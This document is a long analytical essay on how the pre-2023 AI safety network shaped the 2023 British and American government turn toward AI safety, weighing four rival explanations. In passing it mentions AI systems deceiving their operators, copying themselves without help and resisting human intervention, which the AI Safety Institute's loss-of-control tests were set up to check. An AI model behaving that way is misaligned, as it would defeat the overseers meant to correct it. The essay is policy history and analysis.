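# How pre-2023 elite networks shaped the 2023 government turn toward AI safety

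## The network before ChatGPT and the government decisions of 2023

In 2023 the British and American governments began to treat the dangers of the most capable AI systems as a government responsibility. Britain created a public body to test these systems and hosted an international summit about them, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. A few hundred researchers, funders and policy specialists had been working on the same dangers for years, some since the early 2000s, and several went on to advise or join the new British bodies. Observers still disagree about how much of this change the group caused.

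Their subject was catastrophic AI risk. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report for British policymakers, gave the usual definitions. A global catastrophe is a disaster roughly on the scale of losing a tenth of humanity, while an existential catastrophe ends the species or permanently destroys its potential. AI might contribute through deliberate misuse, through accidents, or by concentrating power in a few companies and states. The group's most distinctive worry was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as able as a person across most tasks, might be non-aligned, meaning that its objectives differ from human ones.

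Some of them thought AI might transform the world soon. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, estimated at least a 10% chance that by 2036 AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The organisation, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, recalls the estimate in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.

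### The quiet elite strategy

Until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, most of these people sought influence through private persuasion, expert credibility, donations and staff placements, and did not campaign to the public. This choice can be called the "quiet elite strategy". The first argument for it was that a few policymakers were more likely to listen than the public. The danger lay in machines that nobody had yet built, and AI drew far less public concern than climate change or animal welfare. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, wrote in *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that few people even in that field shared his focus because the issues were speculative and "beyond the planning horizon of most actors". If specialists found the subject too remote, voters were unlikely to campaign about it. But a small number of officials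 and legislators were responsible for dealing with remote dangers, and a few well-credentialed people could meet them in person.

The strategists had a second reason to stay quiet, because they did not know what to ask for. In the same 2020 essay, Muehlhauser wondered whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them. A year later, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he wrote that a lack of "strategic clarity" was one of the things keeping him from giving money away faster.

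Cambridge students working with researchers at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers. The group held an evening event in the House of Commons on how to make AI safe. Sam Hilton, who ran its secretariat, wrote in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review* that it started with about £30,000 and, for its first year or so, the equivalent of one full-time worker. Its membership still grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021. Joining such a group commits a politician to very little, and much of its work concerned pandemics and risk management in general, so its membership is better evidence of access to parliamentarians than of their agreement about AI.

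*Future Proof* used the same method in writing. It came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London policy institute run by two former government advisers, and it opened with endorsements from a former defence secretary, a former cabinet minister and the Astronomer Royal. Most of the recommendations included a cost, which was small enough for an official to approve without opposition. The executive summary ended by inviting readers to meet the experts or book a policy workshop.

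### What existed in November 2022

The best headcount dates from September 2022. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese counted full-time equivalents at each organisation, using staff pages, answers from employees, lists of published authors and LinkedIn. He estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety worldwide, some 300 of them on technical research and 100 on governance, policy and everything else. His figures for individual organisations, grouped by type, are as follows.

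| Kind | Who they were | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Open Philanthropy, the largest, with research staff of its own | 5 |
| Oxford and Cambridge centres | Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford); Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and David Krueger's research group (Cambridge) | 25 |
| Policy and strategy institutes | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Rethink Priorities, Future of Life Institute and others | 45 |
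| Technical groups elsewhere | Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley), Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Conjecture and others | 125 |
| Staff inside AI companies | Safety and policy staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | 75 |
| Independents and students | People at none of the organisations he listed | 90 |

These estimates are uncertain. McAleese's range for the total ran from 140 to 761, and readers who knew the organisations argued for lower policy figures. One of them put the non-technical total nearer 55 than 100, partly because CSET, which McAleese credited with ten people, did not specialise in AI safety. McAleese left out the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had announced its first two hires beyond the founding team only in December 2021.

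Even by the generous count, fewer than a hundred people worldwide worked full time on the policy side of AI safety, and many of their organisations were new. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction-risk statement in May 2023, was founded in 2022. The policy side has since grown faster than the technical side. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that 500 people worked on policy and 600 on technical work.

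However, headcount is a poor guide to the network's reach because the same people held several posts. The three people who contributed the short AI chapter of *Future Proof* had ties to two universities, a London think tank and a leading AI company. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Cambridge centre for existential risk, and Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, then part of the Oxford institute. Jade Leung advised OpenAI on governance while sitting on the board of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The lead author of *Future Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord, was at the Oxford institute and had advised the Prime Minister's Office.

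### Who counts as the network

"The network" here means the funders, research groups, policy specialists and company staff who worked on catastrophic AI risk before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

That leaves out many people who mattered in 2023. It excludes career officials such as Ollie Ilott, who moved from the Prime Minister's private office to direct the new British taskforce, and investors such as Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair. It also excludes scientists who became worried only in 2023, the best known being Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern machine learning. Some of these people came to agree with the network and worked closely with it. But if everyone who ended up worried counted as a member, the network would have carried out the whole turn by definition, and nobody could ask whether it had persuaded anyone.

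Funding doesn't show who belonged to the network either. Open Philanthropy paid for scholarships, career advice and research institutes, and funded CSET and the Wilson Center to give governments better advice. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of his governance grants supported people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy with longtermism and might never have heard of it. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. He had too few sympathetic candidates to fund. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning, supplied many of the network's members and much of its money, but people could belong to the movement or the network without belonging to both.

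### Britain's 2021 strategy

The British government had put the network's central worry into an official document well before ChatGPT. Its *National AI Strategy*, which ministers presented to Parliament in September 2021, included a page on long-term safety, where the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Earlier in the document, the government conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction but insisted that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. It linked to a 2016 magazine article defending that concern by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, the founders of GovAI and the Berkeley centre respectively.

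The strategy committed the Office for AI, a small policy unit, to coordinating work across government to assess long-term risks. It also committed officials to working with the security services, the military and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks. These were the ninth and tenth of ten actions on governance, and neither had a funding figure attached. The summary listed the work on catastrophic risks among the tasks for "next 12 months and beyond". The strategy as a whole was about growth, skills and investment, and it said explicitly that its first focus was on systems already in use.

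The strategy's formal adviser was the UK AI Council, a committee of outside experts that the government had set up in 2019 and that it thanked for a central role in gathering evidence. Its members came from universities and from companies including Microsoft, Mastercard, BT and DeepMind. None represented the Oxford or Cambridge risk centres, although Russell and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, were among the outsiders who contributed to the council's *AI Roadmap* of January 2021. The roadmap made sixteen recommendations on matters such as research funding, data, skills and health care, and none concerned AGI or catastrophe. At the council's meeting on 18 May 2021, officials presented the strategy's emerging themes and singled out diversity and public trust. The minutes do not mention long-term risk either.

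The council is therefore an unlikely source for the AGI passage, and *Future Proof* is a better candidate. Published in June 2021, three months before the strategy, *Future Proof* called for the "upcoming AI strategy" to mention extreme risks explicitly. It warned of human-level AI that is not aligned with human values, and recommended a government capacity to track AI progress (£600,000 a year), more technical experts in government (£1.5 million a year), and computing power for safety research and other socially useful work (£35 million a year). The strategy's page on long-term safety has a counterpart to each of these three recommendations: closer monitoring of progress, a review of technical expertise in government, and a review of the value of research infrastructure.

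Some people in the effective altruism movement credited the report with the passage, and the two are similar enough to make that plausible. But the similarity does not prove who drafted what, and the link to Dafoe and Russell suggests that some officials knew the field's writing first-hand. The network's researchers were certainly pleased. In a joint statement, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the director of the Cambridge centre for existential risk, commended the government, offered their institutions' help, and asked ministers to fund the commitments at the next spending review.

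### The decisions of 2023

The strategy had promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022. The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, and retained little of the earlier concern about long-term risk. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* (2023), by a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, found only one mention of existential risk in it, as an example of the unlikely but severe dangers that regulators should not ignore.

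| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The British government publishes its white paper, which relies on existing regulators and proposes no new AI law. |
| April | The government commits £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, which becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. |
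| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. |
| June | The same three companies promise the British government early access to their models for safety research. |
| October | President Biden signs an executive order that, among much else, requires developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the US government. |
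| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it forms from the Taskforce. |

Ministers attributed the change to ChatGPT. In the foreword to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. A minister launching a new institution has good reason to present it as a response to events, and would be unlikely to credit lobbyists in a foreword. Still, the funding gives her explanation some support. In 2021 the network had asked for £600,000 a year to track AI progress, and the strategy's page on long-term risk included no figure. Nineteen months after that strategy, and after ChatGPT's release, the government allocated £100 million to a single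 unit.

Anyone who had worked at the Oxford or Cambridge centres, however, would have recognised the new institute's subject matter. The government listed misuse, harms to society, weak safeguards and loss of control as AISI's first four areas for testing. For loss of control, staff would check whether advanced models could deceive their operators, copy themselves without help, or adapt when humans tried to intervene.

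## Four accounts of what the network achieved

Donelan credited ChatGPT with the government's change of mind, but AISI's testing plan closely resembled the network's earlier list of worries. People who have written about 2023 explain both facts in four ways. Some think that ChatGPT drew attention to AI and that governments then used the people and proposals the network had ready (the preparation account). Others think that visible progress in AI, company chiefs, newly worried scientists and ambitious politicians would have produced much the same policies without the network (the other-causes account). Critics outside the network say that a group with billionaire funding steered governments toward speculative dangers, which benefited the companies (the capture account). Several people inside the network say that its quiet elite strategy won access to politicians but no public following, and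 made the network somewhat less candid (the neglect account).

The preparation and other-causes accounts are rival explanations of why the turn happened. The capture and neglect accounts are mostly judgements about how it happened and whom it served, so a person can accept either of them along with either explanation.

### Preparation

Since the 1980s political scientists have distinguished the problem a government wants to solve from the solution it adopts. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) traces the distinction to John Kingdon, whose study of American policymaking found that the two can develop separately. Kingdon described three streams. In the first, problems gain and lose attention through crises, scandals and new statistics. In the second, specialists refine proposals, often for years before anybody in power wants one. In the third, elections,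 shifts in public mood and new ministers make action more or less attractive. The streams usually run separately. When they meet, a policy window opens, and for a short period somebody with a prepared proposal can attach it to the problem of the day.

Kingdon's opening example was the health maintenance organisation, a kind of private American health insurer. In the early 1970s Washington was worried, as it often is, about the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes. The head of a policy group had come across the idea of private insurers competing with one another, and it became the government's answer. That person had an idea ready when officials wanted one, but had not made the costs rise or drawn Washington's attention to them.

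Applied to 2023, the model assigns the problem to ChatGPT, the politics to Sunak and the proposals to the network, which could then have mattered a great deal without causing anybody's alarm. Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025), makes a bolder case. Leicht writes about AI policy strategy, largely for people who share the network's worries, and the argument runs roughly like this:

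1. In 2023 politicians wanted somebody to explain AI to them. They were "conscious of their ignorance" and happy to admit it.
2. Few people could give a qualified explanation, and leading safety advocates were among those who could.
3. The advocates offered "a package deal", in which sound information about the technology came with a warning about its risks.
4. Rishi Sunak met prominent advocates repeatedly, and then set up AISI and held the summit.

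Therefore the advocates, by shaping politicians' first encounters with AI, brought about the main policy successes of that year.

A politician could hardly discount the warning, because there was seldom a rival expert's view to compare it with. Since neither side had yet taken a position, the advocates could also talk about national security with conservatives and about restraining big technology companies with liberals.

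Leicht credits the advocates with both persuading Sunak and having something to offer him, which is more than the policy-window model requires. But the essay gives no dates for the meetings and no testimony from Sunak or his staff. Leicht wanted to convince safety advocates that their method had stopped working, and most of those readers already believed it had once worked.

The best reply is that Sunak would have found someone else to explain AI to him. Britain has national academies, large computer science departments and DeepMind's staff. If those experts would have given him the same warning, the network made almost no difference. If they would have explained the technology and then talked about productivity, the network was responsible for the warning and whatever followed from it. The UK AI Council recommended nothing about AGI in 2021, which is weak evidence for the second possibility,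 although many experts changed their minds after ChatGPT.

It is also unclear how prepared the network was. During 2023 some of its members complained that nobody had trained spokespeople, commissioned accessible books or built a policy office for when the public took notice. The network did have trained people, a vocabulary for the dangers, and the modest requests in *Future Proof*, which describe much of what the Taskforce went on to do. It had less to offer on regulation, since even Muehlhauser had been unsure what to ask for. The preparation account is therefore more plausible for the new public bodies than for new laws.

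### Other causes

A published conversation from 2023 contains a short statement of the rival explanation. habryka and OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, debated how open AI policy specialists should be about their beliefs. The first is Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many of the network's members write. OliviaJ had moved to Washington and was recommending AI policies there. Habryka first blamed the quiet strategy for holding the subject back, and then offered a competing story in which everything depended on ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4. Before those, anyone who raised the danger "would have been laughed out of the room". With points that others have added, the argument is this:

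1. The network had made its case for years, and in Britain the result was a page in a strategy with no money attached.
2. ChatGPT, and then GPT-4 in March 2023, let ministers, journalists and scientists see the progress for themselves.
3. People tend to worry about advanced AI once they believe it is coming. Hinton and Bengio needed no policy institute to alarm them.
4. Company chiefs had their own reasons to seek out heads of government, and politicians had their own reasons to want a new subject on which to lead.

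Therefore governments would have taken up AI safety in 2023, in much the same form, if the network had never existed.

People inside the network often accept much of this. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI's practice of releasing its models widely might have done good overall, because ChatGPT had set off the rush of interest among policymakers. OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have warned loudly of extinction before ChatGPT without facing the ridicule that more cautious people feared.

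Sweden offers a comparison. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onward. Its preliminary results showed academics steering the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet, and it suggests that the debate had become more concerned with risk in recent years. The growing concern fits the view that attention did not depend on insiders in London or Washington, but the politicians' quiet fits the preparation account better, because it suggests that a country's experts can have a worried debate without its politicians taking the matter up. The comparison is loose because "risk" in a newspaper covers far more than catastrophe and Swedish academics read the same English-language warnings as everyone else.

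The argument is weakest in its claim of "in much the same form". A minister alarmed by ChatGPT could have worried about fraud, jobs, copyright, schoolwork or election disinformation. None of these worries obviously leads to a public laboratory that checks whether a model can deceive its operators. The March white paper proposed no such laboratory and barely touched on existential risk. It is the best available sample of what the British government wrote about AI after ChatGPT's release and before the spring's meetings. It is still an imperfect test, because white papers take a long time to draft and GPT-4 had been out for only about two weeks.

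The other causes were also entangled with the network. McLean notes that concern about AI safety played at least some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies whose heads visited Downing Street in May 2023. This makes it hard to imagine 2023 without the network. Much of what happened that year might still have happened without its hundred or so policy specialists. But without the two decades of argument as well, it is unclear which companies would exist or what their heads would have told Sunak.

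Habryka also questioned the ChatGPT story because AI safety had already interested Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis in 2015, shortly after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Some powerful people would therefore listen before there was a system like ChatGPT to see. But all three were technologists, so their interest is weak evidence of how a cabinet minister would have reacted.

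### Capture

The fullest version of this charge comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates the social effects of automated decisions. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out its position in 2025. They do not dismiss long-term risks, which they say AlgorithmWatch takes seriously. Their complaint is about how longtermists rank risks, and about who benefits:

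1. Longtermists multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would affect, future generations included. Even a 1% chance of extinction then outweighs any harm that falls only on people alive today.
2. The ranking looks neutral, because nobody favours extinction. In practice it pushes aside rights, dignity and other concerns that are hard to put into numbers.
3. It suits AI companies. If their systems stay under control, profits are safe, and if the systems escape control, profits no longer matter. Either way the companies face no cost in the near term.
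4. Funders who hold this view pay for research on these dangers and for staff close to lawmakers, including a fellow in the office of one of the four senators who led the US Senate's discussions of AI.

Therefore governments spend attention and money on imagined catastrophes, while companies avoid answering for the harm their products do now.

This argument does not require a plot, because donors, companies and politicians might each find the same idea convenient. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, gives company executives a more active role. Kayser-Bril compares them with the tobacco executives of the 1950s, who asked for more research whenever science showed that smoking was dangerous. In this account, AI executives found a better method. They advertised an enormous future danger, which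 made discrimination and deepfakes look small, and presented themselves as the only people able to control what they had built. The evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 but did not pause. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction-risk statement and moments later praised the companies' voluntary rules in America. Kayser-Bril writes that she then pushed for a weaker AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, "a few months later".

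Several details do not fit this account. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction-risk statement, which the Center for AI Safety published, but not the call for a pause, which the Future of Life Institute organised. Kayser-Bril cites American and European documents for the claim that policymakers once used "AI risks" to mean only proven harms, but the British government had written about non-aligned AGI in 2021. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gave extra duties to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, an unlikely result if the campaign aimed to escape regulation. The Commission proposed its main package to loosen the Act in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech. The point about voluntary rules still holds, and it applies to Britain too, where the companies promised early access to their models and the government passed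 no law to require it.

The usual reply to the capture account is that governments can deal with both kinds of risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in the survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, a source of present harm or a benefit, then asked what worried them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the result, puts the number of participants at 10,800. Warnings of catastrophe did not make people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried them more than catastrophe did throughout. In the University of Zurich (2025) announcement, Gilardi said that the public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

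That is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can worry about five things without having to choose between them, whereas a minister has one legislative slot, a fixed budget and a two-day summit. To show that existential risk crowded out present harms in government, a critic would need to identify work on present harms that officials dropped or underfunded in 2023 because they preferred the new subject. Müller and Spielkamp list money that went to safety research, including $336 million from Open Philanthropy, but they do not name a government programme that lost out.

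Another reply to their first premise is that extinction can be a priority without counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive means about 80 million expected deaths, and an official who has never heard of longtermism would take that seriously. Müller and Spielkamp answer that the 1% is unreliable, because researchers get such figures by asking experts for their opinions and cannot observe how often civilisations lose control of AI. They are right about where the numbers come from, but an unreliable probability may be too low as well as too high, and governments prepare for wars and pandemics on similar judgements.

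Some people tried to reconcile these camps before 2023. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. It suggested that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about distant ones could work together on publication norms for risky research, rules for military AI and the protection of public debate from AI manipulation. Adam Gleave, one of McLean's interviewees, likewise said that both groups want independent audits and safety requirements that a system must meet before release. Müller and Spielkamp accept that such cooperation is possible in theory, but say it breaks down when one side treats its own risk as categorically more important. Their claim is about how the network's members behaved once they had influence, so evidence of their conduct in office is more relevant to it than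 philosophical argument.

### Neglect of the public

The people who make this complaint are mostly members or close observers of the network, and Leicht is one of them. The same essay that credits the advocates with AISI says that their method left them with too little political support to protect it. Put together with Habryka's objections to secrecy, the case looks like this:

1. The network, like the effective altruism movement that much of it came from, decided to be "an elite movement" and made little effort to reach the general public.
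2. For about five years its governance specialists were usually the loudest voices against speaking publicly about extinction, because they feared that it would "make us look like clowns".
3. Politicians pay a price for a policy when voters or a party insist on it. People tell pollsters that they approve of AI safety rules, but few count them among their priorities.
4. People who conceal their connections find it very hard to win back trust after somebody exposes them.

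Therefore the network gained access that it could not defend once governments changed or the press took an interest.

*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is unusually frank about the concealment. OliviaJ had heard second-hand that a congressional office took somebody less seriously after they mentioned extinction. In meetings, OliviaJ was therefore tempted to pass quickly over extinction and talk about terrorists and foreign adversaries, which were real concerns but not the main one. OliviaJ thought this led to a tone unlike that of somebody "who thinks we all might die", and to officials who might mention catastrophe in a press release without believing in it. A few governance specialists had also asked OliviaJ to play down their friendship if anybody enquired.

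Habryka objected more to the hidden ties than to the softened message. He had heard from many people that effective altruists in Washington were recruiting one another into important policy jobs while asking recruits to keep quiet about how well they knew each other. He also complained about Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and later ran the RAND Corporation, a large American policy institute. Matheny had told a senator he did not know how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were or how soon they might arise. Habryka thought this evasive, although many honest experts would give the same answer.

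Habryka changed his mind about secrecy because of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in fraud in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among effective altruism's largest donors and had been lobbying for a friendly federal law. Habryka could not distinguish Bankman-Fried's methods from those of other effective altruists in Washington. After the collapse, he argued, the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. He feared a reaction like McCarthyism once officials noticed how much influence a tight-knit group had acquired.

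Habryka also thinks the collapse freed people to speak by discrediting the old consensus. Some ignored the advice to stay quiet, and he says their open letters and articles "actually" moved policy. Others in the network think ChatGPT gave people the courage. Its release and the collapse came in the same month, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. The letters also differed from ordinary outside advocacy. The extinction-risk statement was public, but its influence came from the professors and chief executives who signed it.

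Critics of the strategy link the lack of a constituency to a narrow social world. Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees called the field too insular, and three said it had underrated public support and government policy as routes to safety. These are minimum counts because McLean did not raise every topic with every person. The sample was also small and not random. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, condemned the hope of solving the problem through "elite shady back-room deals". Richard Ngo described a field that gathered money, posts and secrets in a way that outsiders could not easily distinguish from simply seeking power.

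Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that donors close to effective altruism dominate the funding of AI safety, and that funders and researchers often share offices, friends and homes in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The article is mainly about research. Safety researchers publish quickly, on their own forums and often without peer review, so they give up the trust that scientists get from slower institutions. This leaves a politician's adviser with less basis for deciding whether to believe them. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which makes hostility an unlikely motive for the article and is also an example of the close ties it describes.

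The best defence of the strategy is that the network could not have campaigned publicly instead. It had few people to spare, and before ChatGPT it had nothing to show the public except arguments. A former researcher at the Oxford institute recalls a discussion there in about 2019 of how to repair relations with AI ethics researchers before the quarrel became public, but nobody had time to do it. OliviaJ added that in a crowded public debate, other people's concerns might have drawn attention away from the extinction risk. This defence is strong for the years up to 2022 but weaker for the months after, when the network had money and famous allies and the public was paying attention.

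### Inside work and outside work

Among AI safety advocates, the neglect account has turned into an ongoing argument about inside work (advising or staffing governments and companies) and outside work (campaigns, press and mass organising). By 2026, defenders of inside work were saying that their colleagues undervalued it because they could not see it. The press does not report a private note to a minister's adviser or a question quietly added to an international reporting form, and outsiders notice only the speech or treaty that comes later. Defenders of inside work also think that campaigners spend too much effort on a moratorium that no government will adopt, and too little on measures that could pass, such as compulsory reporting of serious incidents.

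How well inside work succeeds depends on the country. In France, the president and a handful of advisers control most of the AI policy that the EU has not already decided. An advocate who spends a few months helping one of those advisers with unrelated problems may get a call when AI comes up, while opening the first meeting with extinction may lose the contact. In Britain, ministers sit in Parliament and backbenchers can press them, so it makes more sense to brief ordinary members, and their support is more likely to outlast one prime minister.

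The objections are mostly about incentives. An adviser who hopes to be invited back has reason to tell officials what they already find acceptable. People outside the room don't hear the briefings, so they can't correct bad ones. Advisers can also lose access to a minister's office after an election. The more thoughtful people on each side concede that they depend on the other, because newspapers made officials willing to hear about AI risk and someone then had to offer a workable proposal.

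Both kinds of work took place in Britain within a few weeks of each other in spring 2023. The open letter calling for a pause came before the Taskforce, and the Downing Street meeting came before the extinction-risk statement. An account that credits only one kind of work needs evidence of what ministers had read or heard by a particular date.

### Which accounts fit together

The preparation and neglect accounts are compatible, and Leicht holds both. A network can staff a new institute and still have no voters who would miss it. The preparation account is also closer to the capture account than proponents of either would like. Leicht and AlgorithmWatch both describe a small, well-connected group that had explanations ready and gained influence over people who knew less. They disagree about whether the explanations were sound and whether the public had consented to them.

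The other-causes account and the capture account can both be true only in Kayser-Bril's version of capture, where company chiefs did most of the persuading and the network was barely necessary. In Müller and Spielkamp's version, donors steered governments, which cannot be true if those governments would have gone the same way without them.

The preparation account conflicts most sharply with Habryka's version of the neglect account. If quiet briefings helped prepare the government for the turn, the years of discretion were useful. Habryka guesses that the network could have spoken out at least a year earlier than it did, perhaps as early as 2015. If so, discretion delayed the turn. The two accounts cannot both be right about the same decision, but they may be right about different ones. For example, quiet work may have affected who got hired, while public statements affected when the prime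 minister became interested.

Five questions of fact separate the accounts.

| Question | One possible answer | A rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who persuaded ministers? | The network's advocates reached them before they had decided what to do, which favours preparation. | Company chiefs, officials or newly worried scientists got there first, which favours other causes. |
| Who did the work in the new public bodies? | People from the network filled posts that few others could have filled, which favours preparation. If they also neglected present harms, it favours capture. | Career officials and engineers from industry did most of it, which favours other causes. |
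| Why did scientists sign the extinction-risk statement? | The network's arguments and invitations persuaded them, which favours preparation. | They had already changed their minds after seeing the new models, and the network only collected names, which favours other causes. |
| Who gained from the ties to AI companies? | Governments got access to models that they could not otherwise have tested, which favours preparation. | Companies got a responsible image and escaped binding rules, which favours capture. |
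| What lasted? | The institutions kept their staff and purpose under new governments, which weakens the neglect account. | New leaders dropped or redirected them and few voters objected, which strengthens it. |

Governments publish lists of ministers' meetings and the names of senior appointees, and anyone can check whether an institute still exists. It is harder to establish what changed a scientist's or a prime minister's mind, because most of the testimony comes from people who had a reason to claim or refuse credit.

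## Who persuaded the British government in spring 2023

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. Within eleven weeks Rishi Sunak had announced an international summit on AI safety and secured a promise of early access to new models. Published accounts name about a dozen people who had some part in the change. Most were investors, political advisers or heads of AI companies, and few had belonged to the network before ChatGPT's release.

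### A taskforce for the economy

The first official plans for responding to ChatGPT were mainly about industry. In December 2022 the UK AI Council, the advisory committee whose 2021 roadmap had ignored AGI, sent the government a memo about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Five of its members expanded on the memo in the AI Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023), which called for Britain to build up its own companies, encourage adoption and secure access for national security. It also proposed a "proving ground" where people could assess models before deployment. AISI later did much the same work, so the idea of a public testing body had at least one source outside the network.

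The government first mentioned the Taskforce in March, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy. Its main designer was Matt Clifford, who had co-founded Entrepreneurs First, a firm that backs new company founders, and chaired ARIA, a public research-funding agency. Clifford says on his website that he led the design work. In an interview five days before the white paper came out, he said the government had asked him which AI capabilities Britain should own and which it could buy access to (Warnock, 2023, *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF's Matt Clifford*). He talked about a language model for public services and about state-owned computing power, but he also said that the market supplied too little alignment research and that governments might fund it.

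The network welcomed the white paper. The Cambridge centre for existential risk, CSER, published a response in which a researcher quoted the passage on existential risks from AGI, called the plan for a central risk function encouraging, and looked forward to advising on it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also praised the white paper in its submission to the science department, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, but noted that a lot had happened since March. People are polite in consultation responses and may be blunter in private, but neither response suggests the start of a campaign to reverse the policy.

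Ministers discussed AI in Cabinet in mid-April, and on 24 April they gave the Taskforce £100 million. That sum is weaker evidence of alarm about AI than it appears. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Sunak talked about growth, jobs and public services. The money was for infrastructure and buying AI for the public sector, with the first pilots due within six months. Donelan said the Taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, but the reason she gave was that businesses and the public needed to trust AI before they would adopt it.

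By June, the government was describing the Taskforce differently. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, which announced his appointment as chair, said that the Taskforce would identify and tackle the "unique safety challenges" of foundation models. ChatGPT and ordinary industrial ambition can explain why the Taskforce existed and had money, but not why ministers turned much of its attention to danger within about eight weeks.

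### Warnings inside Downing Street

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a *New Statesman* investigation based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, gives the most detailed account of the private warnings. It centres on Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and former government adviser who became Sunak's adviser on AI. When de Zoete arrived in Downing Street, he told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently visited the White House. They had warned officials there that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks the models might pose. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

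Dunn puts de Zoete's arrival in 2022. The UK government's biography, *Henry De Zoete*, dates his job as the Prime Minister's AI adviser to 2023–2024 but also lists him as a member of the Cabinet Office board from 2020, so he could have spoken to Case before he had the title. The date of the White House visit is also unclear. Biden's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* lists Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as guests on 4 May 2023. If de Zoete meant that meeting, the briefing he arranged may well have been the Downing Street meeting of 24 May. If he meant an earlier, private visit, the companies had been warning both governments for longer than the public record shows.

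According to Dunn, Altman also met Sunak in "early 2023" and played him a convincing deepfake of Sunak's own voice. This may have happened before the May meeting, but "early 2023" could also mean May, since Sunak himself has used "early '23" for when he was planning the November summit with six months to go.

The other warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, who told Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, that superintelligence carried huge risks. Officials had been worrying about chatbots launching nuclear weapons, but Hinton was more immediately concerned about persuasion. According to someone in the room, he pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a crowd to the Capitol in January 2021 just by tweeting, and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do. Dunn places the conversation shortly after ChatGPT's launch and does not report that Burghart passed the warning on to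 Sunak.

| Person | Role | Tie to the network before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's AI adviser | None known. Y Combinator, an investment firm that Altman once ran, had backed his company |
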